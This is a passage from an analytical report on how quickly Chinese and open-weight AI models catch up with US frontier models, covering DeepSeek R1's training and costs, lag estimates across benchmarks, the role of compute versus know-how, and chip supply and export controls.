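DeepSeek answered eight months later. Its researchers told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In *DeepSeek-R1*, they wrote that V3's base model had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledged that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". The base model might therefore have picked up knowledge from OpenAI's models indirectly. DeepSeek denied including such text on purpose.

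If DeepSeek's dates are right, that text cannot have come from o1, because the base model's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek also could not simply have collected o1's reasoning later, because OpenAI showed users the final answers but hid the chain of thought. It could still have collected those answers, or used older OpenAI models to write or grade training examples.

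Two outside experts found DeepSeek's denial fairly credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure, but noted that other labs had obtained very good results with DeepSeek's recipe. Those results show that DeepSeek could have managed without OpenAI's outputs, but not that it did. DeepSeek has not published the training data, which would settle the matter. Peer review helped clarify the algorithms. Another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that "DeepSeek basically showed its hand" on them.

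Amodei suggested to ChinaTalk that a statistical test might detect distillation, because a model trained on another model's outputs tends to pick up that model's mannerisms. Even a positive result would be ambiguous in this case, because a base model trained on web data containing thousands of OpenAI's answers would probably have picked up some of the same mannerisms.

The accidental borrowing may also have mattered more than it first appears. GRPO trains the model on differences within a group of 16 answers, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 are wrong. DeepSeek attributes the base model's ability to find plausible solutions to the large amount of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning in its pre-training data, and OpenAI's models wrote an unknown part of that text. Measuring how much that part contributed would require a paired training run like the one CNAS describes,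 which would cost several million dollars for V3.

### What the cost figures leave out

DeepSeek reported its costs in hours of use on the H800, an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3, later stages | 124,000 | $0.25 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.20 million |
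| R1, including its training examples | 46,000 | $0.09 million |

The total is just under $5.9 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments, and the R1 figure leaves out preparatory experiments on a model with 30 billion parameters. Neither figure includes salaries or the price of buying the chips. Many people nevertheless compared the total with the billions that American companies spend in a year.

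V3's $5.6 million training cost evidently leaves out most of DeepSeek's computing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which Amodei valued at around $1 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed the number, and some of those chips were poorly suited to training. If all of them had been as useful as an H800, they could have supplied the chip-hours used to train V3 in a little over two days. A fair comparison for the $5.6 million is the cost of one American training run. Amodei put that cost at "a few $10M's" for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

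The number of operations used in training is a better measure because it does not depend on rental prices. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates about 4×10^24 operations for R1 and 4×10^25 for o1. The R1 figure is easy to check with a common rule of thumb, that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3×10^24. The o1 figure is a guess, which assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o, whose size it has never disclosed, and that the reasoning stage added few operations.

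If the guess is right, DeepSeek got similar results in mathematics with a tenth of the compute. But nearly all of the difference lies in the base models, so the ratio mostly reflects V3's efficiency and is hardly any guide to what DeepSeek saved by following o1. Those savings would be in research, because DeepSeek could skip dead ends once OpenAI had found an approach that worked. None of the published costs include that research.

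### A falling cost curve, or a lead of a few months

Amodei argued that investors had misread the event. By a rough estimate, the cost of training a model to a given standard was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before Amodei's essay, so a model of the same quality should have been three to four times cheaper to train by then. V3 was also weaker than Sonnet, which Amodei treated as worth another factor of two. An eightfold drop in cost would therefore have been normal, and the real drop was probably smaller. The novelty was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected saving.

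In Amodei's account, R1 followed so quickly because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and a company could still get huge gains by spending $1 million instead of $100,000. He called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could briefly make good reasoning models, and predicted that it would end once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions or billions on this training. He guessed in January that turning V3 into R1 had been very cheap, and DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 supports that guess.

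From this Amodei concluded that chips mattered more than ever. He argued that efficiency gains spread to everyone and that companies use them to build better models rather than to cut budgets, so the side with more chips stays ahead. In his view, AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, and only export controls could keep China from getting them. Amodei had argued for stricter controls before R1 appeared, and Anthropic stood to benefit from them, so his argument is advocacy as well as analysis. In the ChinaTalk interview he also said that staying ahead by accelerating leaves less time to be careful than holding the adversary back. That agrees with the formal models, where slowing the follower lengthens the lead without making the follower stronger.

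On the opposing reading, the four months between o1-preview and R1 are a sign of how long leads now last. OpenAI had introduced a new way to improve models, and before spring a competitor was giving away a comparable model. Obsolete calculated that R1 was about 27 times cheaper to use than o1. This left OpenAI very little time to charge high prices for reasoning of that quality. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further, arguing that the controls might be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to use scarce chips more efficiently. Amodei rejected this, arguing that DeepSeek had not been much shorter of chips than its American rivals.

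The two sides are largely describing different leads, one in know-how that can last four months and one in chips that lasts for years. Pilz and colleagues' model would also predict this difference. The two sides do disagree about what happens next. If Amodei is right, followers should have fallen further behind as reasoning models became expensive to train. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that Chinese models had not fallen far behind, and tentatively suggested that this was because the gap in total compute had not changed much either. Amodei's forecast has therefore not come true so far, but it depended on a widening gap in chips, which has not clearly happened either.

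### What rivals learned from o1's release

OpenAI withheld almost everything a rival would want to copy, including the weights, the training recipe and the chains of thought. Outsiders did learn that the approach worked, that it involved reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and what scores it could reach. DeepSeek produced an equivalent in four months. Alibaba had also released a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024, two months before R1.

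A company that knows an approach works can put its best people and chips on it instead of spreading them over many uncertain ideas. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one had shown it was possible. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, so nobody could train directly on its reasoning, but this seems to have delayed rivals by a few months at most.

This is strong evidence that secrecy about the method was not enough to keep reasoning models to one company, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI's release caused R1. DeepSeek had been using reinforcement learning to teach models mathematics since early 2024 and might have arrived at R1-Zero anyway. The release brought R1 forward by two months if DeepSeek would otherwise have got there by March 2025, and by a year if it would otherwise have taken until January 2026. Even people at DeepSeek can only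 guess which is closer.

DeepSeek then released what OpenAI had hidden. R1 shows users its full reasoning, and DeepSeek published the model's weights along with several smaller models distilled from it. Sun told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1. Several other Chinese companies followed DeepSeek in releasing their weights, including Baidu, which had previously defended closed models. American companies were also free to use the methods. Keeping a method secret therefore protects a leader only until a competent rival publishes an equivalent.

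### Whether R1 was typical

The four-month figure comes from R1, which people study because it succeeded. Companies that tried to reproduce o1 and failed did not write papers about it, so the figure describes one of the fastest followers, not an average one. The skill was also easy to reproduce without help, because a computer can mark mathematics and programming problems automatically. Guo and colleagues say that reliable rewards are difficult to construct for tasks such as writing. When a computer can't mark the answers, a follower has more reason to borrow a stronger model's answers or judgments.

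The reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero and R1 was also unusually cheap. It took about 5% as many chip-hours as V3, an amount almost any serious developer could afford. If a reasoning stage costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a follower may know exactly how to match it but lack the chips.

DeepSeek's later record gives some support to the view that R1 was exceptional. Its later models, including V4, have not reached the frontier. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of training on Claude's outputs. The accusation is not evidence about how DeepSeek made R1 more than a year earlier. But if it is correct, DeepSeek still thought a rival's outputs were worth using, even after showing how far a model could get without reasoning copied from another model.

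## How far followers trail the leaders

R1 matched o1 in mathematics within about four months of o1-preview's release, but R1 is only one example of a fast follower, and these were the tests that suited it best. Several groups have since measured the delay across many models and tests, and their estimates for 2026 models range from just over one month to ten months.

### From test scores to months

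Converting a gap into months requires a scale that covers old and new models, and a rule for reading dates off it. The ECI's method comes from the statistics of school exams. As *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains, each model gets a single ability score. Each benchmark gets a difficulty (the ability at which a model scores 50%) and a slope (how sharply scores rise with ability). Epoch AI fits all these numbers together to match the observed results as closely as possible, so a model can get a score without being run on every benchmark.

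Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has 151.6 points in Epoch AI's score table. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.0 on 7 August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Measured from Gemini 3 Pro, the first model to score above K2.6, the lag is 153 days, or 5.0 months. Measured from GPT-5, which K2.6 had overtaken, it is 8.4 months. A straight line between the two earlier models' scores crosses 151.6 around 24 September, which gives a lag of 6.8 months.

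All three answers come from the same uncertain scores. Epoch's range for K2.6 runs from 148.4, below GPT-5, to 159.3, above every American model in the table at the time. The American scores are probably wrong in the same direction, so the lag is less uncertain than that range suggests, but still too uncertain for the decimals to be meaningful.

### The main estimates

Epoch AI has used the ECI to compare American models with Chinese ones since 2023 and, separately, closed models with open-weight ones from any country. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) applied a similar exam-style method to DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How far behind are open models?* examines 17 benchmarks one at a time. It sets score thresholds, usually every 5 percentage points, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one.

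*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which compares models' hacking skills. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that is designed for comparisons over time.

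| Source and measure | Date | Follower | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | October 2025 | Open-weight models | 3 |
| Epoch AI, ECI, average since 2023 | Data to December 2025 | Chinese models | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, ECI, average since January 2026 | May 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 |
| CAISI, five fields | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 to 6 |
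| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 2026 | Open-weight models | 8 to 10 |
| Clark, quoting AISI, hacking | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, ECI | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| The same, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Mozilla, task length | September 2026 | Open-weight models | 4.4 |
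| Raschka, Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.1 |

Epoch's figures for Chinese and open-weight models differ, even though many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, partly because the figures cover different periods. The seven-month average for Chinese models goes back to 2023, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that Chinese open models trailed by notably more than open models in general until July 2024, and by about the same amount since then.

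The four-month figure also depends on how a gap in points is converted into months. Epoch puts the average gap since January 2026 at 8 points and compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

### Why the estimates differ

The tests matter most. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. Some of CAISI's scores show where the two pictures part:

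| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, competition mathematics | 96% | 95% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience, expert science problems | 74% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software engineering | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 32% | 46% |

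V4 Pro kept up in science and mathematics but fell 16 or 17 points behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are not public. It scored 460 points below GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, on CAISI's ability scale. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4 Pro's.

*How far behind are open models?* finds a gap almost twice as wide on private benchmarks as on public ones. This may be because developers tune their models to public tests or fail to remove the questions from their training data. But some of the private figures probably overstate the gap. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. The ARC puzzles pass through the closed labs' servers during testing. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose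 versions sometimes work less well than the originals.

Those analysts still suspect that the gap in real work is wider than even the private tests suggest, because developers train on the kinds of tasks that are easy to turn into benchmarks. Users' experience offers some support for this. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the tests they chose, but their own firm, SemiAnalysis, prefers Fable for daily work.

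The gap also depends on the kind of work. In July, Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and about five months behind on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. On FrontierMath, K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Moonshot's announcement compared K3 with American models on 35 benchmarks, including 12 for vision, 12 for agents and 8 for coding, but none for hacking and no serious test of mathematics. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and Fable 5 on 12.

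All these estimates use release dates, so they miss any models the leader has built but not released. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Followers also hold models back, but *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* argues that Chinese labs do less safety testing, which could add about a month to the true lag.

Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is growing. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI finds that the lag in hacking has shrunk, with open models 6 to 10 months behind in its 2025 tests and closer in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. Open models took 8.5 months for reasoning models and about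 five to six months for agents, and Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era.

That trend rests on three points, and the benchmarks were chosen partly by taste. The 8.5-month gap is measured from o1-preview to an updated R1 in May 2025, because the original R1 fell short on the tests used. Raschka counts the original R1 and gets 130 days. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended a similar trend of shrinking gaps and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka found that the best open model was 93 days behind on that date.

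### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. When its weights came out, they were 95 days behind the public frontier. K3.1 Pro followed in October. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes the model as the same base model with substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) reports that it passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

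Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the Progress Index, a level Anthropic had reached with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Moonshot was therefore 52 days behind when it launched the model on 23 October, 64 days behind when it released the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release, so an estimate made on release day gives the smallest lag. By December, the frontier model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368.

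The same lag also leaves followers further behind in capability when progress is faster. Mozilla calculates that with a 4.4-month lead, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, assuming that closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. If it doubles every four months, as *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates for software engineering, the ratio rises to 2.1.

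### Copying, or a smaller budget?

Since 2023, Chinese models have stayed between a few months and a little over a year behind the leading models, while both have improved greatly. Copying each advance after a fixed delay would produce this pattern.

Two programs that learned nothing from each other could produce it too, much as in Pilz and colleagues' model. If each side's effective compute (its compute multiplied by how efficiently it uses it) doubles at the same steady rate, a follower with a fixed fraction of the leader's stays a fixed number of doublings behind:

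lag = doubling time × log₂(leader's effective compute ÷ follower's)

For example, if a follower has an eighth of the leader's effective compute and both double theirs every two months, the lag stays at six months. This assumes that efficiency improves equally fast on both sides, which is questionable. A follower with far fewer chips can run far fewer experiments, so without any help its methods should improve more slowly and its lag should grow. In 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls it "surprising" that the closed models' margin has not grown, given the difference in compute. This is some evidence of leakage from leaders to followers, though what leaked could be published methods that would have spread at any pace of racing.

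A sudden speed-up by the leader helps distinguish the two explanations, because a follower that copies would speed up some months later and an independent one would carry on as before. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* identifies one clear break in the trend of the past five years, the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, and a possible second, when agents improved sharply in November 2025. Both times, according to Cloutier and colleagues, a closed lab jumped ahead and open models closed that gap within nine months. This looks more like following than coincidence. But they also report that every major lab was publishing research on reasoning by mid-2024, so some followers may already have been working toward reasoning models.

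Compute alone does not determine how far a company trails, since some companies with plenty of chips are behind Moonshot. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, and Meta's Muse Wonder scores below Moonshot's K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index. Leakage could be keeping Moonshot close, but so could better engineers or greater effort, and a ranking of scores cannot show which it is.

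### When the leader withholds a model

Outsiders cannot distill from a model they cannot query, so a withheld model is the closest thing to an experiment on how much distillation helps followers. If followers match it as quickly as they match models on sale, distilling from the newest model cannot be a major reason they catch up so fast. If they take much longer, it may be.

The best case so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic opened only to selected users on 7 April 2026. It has no published ECI score, but *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates one of 161, with a range of 158 to 166. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released publicly on 9 June, scores 160 and is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos, so it can stand in for Mythos on indexes that don't include Mythos. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores above Fable 5 on the Progress Index.

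The following table shows how far Moonshot's releases trailed four American models. The 95 days in the GPT-5.5 row run from OpenAI's release of that model to 27 July, Moonshot's stated deadline for releasing K3's weights, so the row assumes Moonshot released them that day.

| American model | Access | Release in 2026 | Days until Moonshot released equally strong weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Selected users | 7 April | 211, judged by Fable 5 |
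| GPT-5.5 | Public | 23 April | 95 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Public | 9 June | 148 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Public | 1 September | 64 |

Moonshot took about twice as long to match Mythos Preview as it took on average to match the other three models, but that doesn't show that withholding Mythos Preview worked. K3.1 Pro was the matching model in three of the four rows, so the lags in those rows differ only because Anthropic released its models on different dates. Mythos Preview's lag is 63 days longer than Fable 5's because it launched 63 days earlier, and that difference would be the same whether or not Moonshot had distilled from Fable 5.

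Other tests put the date months earlier or later. Cloutier and colleagues think Kimi K3 may already have beaten Fable 5 on their tests. If it did, Moonshot matched Mythos Preview in 100 days. On the ECI, K3 scored only about 155.5 in July, and Moonshot's trend line reaches 161 on 23 December, eight and a half months after Mythos Preview's launch.

The experiment was also weak because followers soon had good substitutes. GPT-5.5 was available 16 days after Mythos Preview and scores 158 on the ECI, or 159 in its Pro version. Fable 5 followed seven weeks later. A proper test would need a model well ahead of anything on sale and a leader that withheld it for longer than the usual lag.

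Hacking comes closer to such a test, because American companies block much of it even in the models they sell. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 "significantly below" the newest frontier models at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2% on the ExploitBench benchmark, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% with their safeguards switched off. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 in none.

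K3 was thus close to the frontier in coding, where anyone can buy a stronger model's answers, but far behind in hacking, where stronger models usually refuse to answer. The Decoder suggests in its headline that the reason is distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot's priorities could explain the difference equally well. None of the 35 benchmark results it published were for hacking, so it may not have been training for that.

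K3.1 Pro is weak evidence for the second explanation. Maier reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. Moonshot would have had little reason to reduce a skill the model lacked, so the extra reinforcement learning may have added much of it. A computer can check whether an exploit works, as it can check answers in mathematics, so this training doesn't need a stronger model to supply the answers.

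Moonshot may also have found ways around the American safeguards, and it knew from Anthropic's announcement that such skills were achievable. Because the company trimmed the model, tests of the public weights would understate what it had achieved. It is therefore unknown how long Moonshot took to match Mythos Preview at hacking, if it has. AISI warned that the narrower gap in its 2026 tests did not indicate whether open models would replicate Mythos Preview's jump.

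## How much of performance comes from compute and how much from know-how

Chinese models have trailed American ones by a fairly steady number of months, either because Chinese developers copy American work or because their compute has stayed a steady fraction of America's. Rivals can copy know-how, but they have to buy, rent or smuggle chips, so the more a lead depends on compute, the less of it they can copy.

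Suppose a leader has 10 times a follower's compute and gets three times as much out of each unit, so its effective compute is 30 times larger. If all of its know-how leaked to the follower, its effective compute would still be 10 times larger. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so the leader would keep about two thirds of its capability lead.

### What 809 models show

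Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much each part contributes. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual

The score is a model's result, corrected for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Using its log-odds, ln(score/(1 − score)), keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%. By this equation, ten times more training compute would raise a score from 70% to 84%.

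The period term measures what developers in general gained from one period to the next, for example from published methods. The developer term is the "secret sauce" of the title, an efficiency advantage that a company shows across its models. The residual covers the remaining differences between one company's models from about the same time.

Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a multiple of compute. The period term for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.69, so developers in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score.

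Company effects explain 14% to 18% of the differences in performance between models, while compute explains 32% in the full sample and nearly half remains unexplained. Among models from a single company, those at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after allowing for compute and date. Some models may specialize in work the test doesn't cover, but it also seems that a company with a good training recipe can't count on consistently good results.

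At the frontier, compute contributes far more to performance than know-how does. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in their last, which they summarize as 80% to 90%. The next table breaks down the improvement between those two models. It also compares the first model to score at least 15% with the smallest one from a major developer to do so.

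| Change in log-odds due to | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Model scoring at least 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which dwarfs a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods.

### Why last year's level is cheap

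Below the frontier, know-how matters more than compute. Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Google's Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally to this reduction. When small developers are included, the compute needed to score 15% fell by a factor of nearly 8,000.

Pilz and colleagues' model predicts that once methods spread, a follower can reach last year's level of performance cheaply, while a leader with more chips uses the same methods to go further.

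The company estimates fit this pattern. Microsoft and Nvidia are estimated to be about 60 times as efficient as small developers, but neither has the leading model. Google's factor is about 6 and that of Alibaba's Qwen team about 7, so these figures don't show that American companies in general know more than Chinese ones. DeepSeek, which is famous for its efficiency, has a factor of only 2.3. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are around 10 and 9, but they are too imprecise to rule out no advantage at all.

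### How far to trust the estimate

Leading companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, so for large proprietary models, including GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues relied on outside guesses from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The −1.3 in the table means GPT-4.5 did much worse for its compute than Llama 2 70B, each judged against its own company's other models, but an overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute would produce the same result. Compute remains the largest source of frontier progress when the guessed figures are excluded, though that analysis also omits several of the most important models.

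The 80% to 90% figure also depends on applying one slope to models of every size. When Mertens and colleagues fitted only the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times more compute added 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. Converted in the same way, shared progress among those models was equivalent to about a 50-fold increase in compute. These estimates are rough because the sample is so small, but they suggest that know-how matters more near the frontier than the headline result implies.

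The equation also cannot separate what a company invented from what it took from others. Mertens and colleagues count "teacher models" as part of a company's secret sauce, so a developer that trains on a rival's outputs simply looks efficient. Minitron 4B is an example, although its teacher was Nvidia's own model. Nvidia cut down a larger model and then distilled the original into the smaller one, and the compute figure appears to cover only the distillation. Shared progress also has mixed sources, since methods can become common through publication, leaks or independent discovery.

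Most of the analysis uses one benchmark. On a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress was worth a factor of 11, and the efficiency gap between models from the same company was larger, at a factor of 186. The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, because nobody had recorded how much compute those models used while answering. R1 caught up with o1 through a cheap reasoning stage, so a study without such models probably understates what know-how has been worth since.

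### Methods that work better with more compute

A leaked method may be worth less to a follower with less compute than to the leader it came from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years. Together, the innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain at that scale, and most gave less than a twofold gain on their own.

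The biggest exception was the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. In the experiments, a Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The saving grows to 352-fold when extrapolated to 2023 training budgets. A better balance between model size and training data, which developers adopted after 2022, also helps more in larger models. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

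The estimated total gain from new ideas is 3,360-fold for a 2023 budget of about 10^22 operations, but perhaps only 20-fold for a budget of 10^16. If the gain grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute between those points, a developer with a tenth of another's compute gets a little less than half as much gain from the same ideas.

It also takes compute to discover which methods work well, because a method that greatly improves large models may show little benefit in small ones. This makes it hard for a follower with few chips to find the next Transformer. It also makes leaks more valuable, because a leader that has shown a method works at full scale has already run the test that takes the most compute.

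These conclusions come from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than current ones, and cover innovations only up to 2023. The gain from Transformers at full scale is extrapolated over several orders of magnitude, and a better-tuned LSTM might have made it smaller.

### How large the compute gap is

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Neither has Alibaba's resources, so this ratio doesn't measure the gap between the two countries. National estimates are a little lower. Wang and Parrack, for example, give sevenfold and ninefold ratios. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset was in the United States and 15% was in China, but a chip's location doesn't show who is using it.

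The difference is greater between the largest individual sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of Huawei's Horinger complex in Inner Mongolia to estimate its power capacity from the size and number of its cooling units, and from that how many chips it held. They estimate that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (range 36,000 to 141,000). Only two other sites they found in China are likely to match or slightly exceed it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

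Huawei doesn't make enough chips for China to make up for its smaller sites by having more of them. By the end of March 2026 it had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips. Each has 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, and together they have less than Colossus 2. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Huawei is currently most short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

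A follower may not need nearly as much total compute as the leader. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China needs only enough chips to train one frontier model. It judged that China could match training runs that use about 100,000 chips, and possibly several times that many, but that a single frontier model might require millions by 2030.

### Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips

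Comparisons between Huawei and Nvidia understate China's compute, because Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips too. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that these developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is about nine times the power Horinger's chips use now, and Nvidia's chips do more with each watt. Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where it ships goods and China records where they were made, so servers that travel through a third country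 produce this kind of mismatch. Many of the servers may be ordinary ones that China can legally buy, but the Indonesian and Malaysian shipments average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which suggests AI servers. The 1.5-gigawatt total rests on data that their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides them with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. American authorities are investigating whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. Export controls covered physical shipments but left remote access largely open until November 2026, when the Commerce Department's export control bureau issued a rule to restrict it (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's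 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers with advanced American chips now need a license if they provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

Chinese chips are becoming more useful. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek still ran most of its traffic on Western hardware and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. By December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Training is harder than serving users, but Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that developers are beginning to train on Chinese chips too. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware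 Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible.

All of this probably makes the real gap smaller than a count of Huawei's chips suggests. It affects Epoch AI's tenfold ratio less, because that ratio compares what companies spend on compute and should include chips they rent.

### Whether efficiency can make up the difference

Epoch AI concludes that a developer with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully compensate by using it better. Greater efficiency closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

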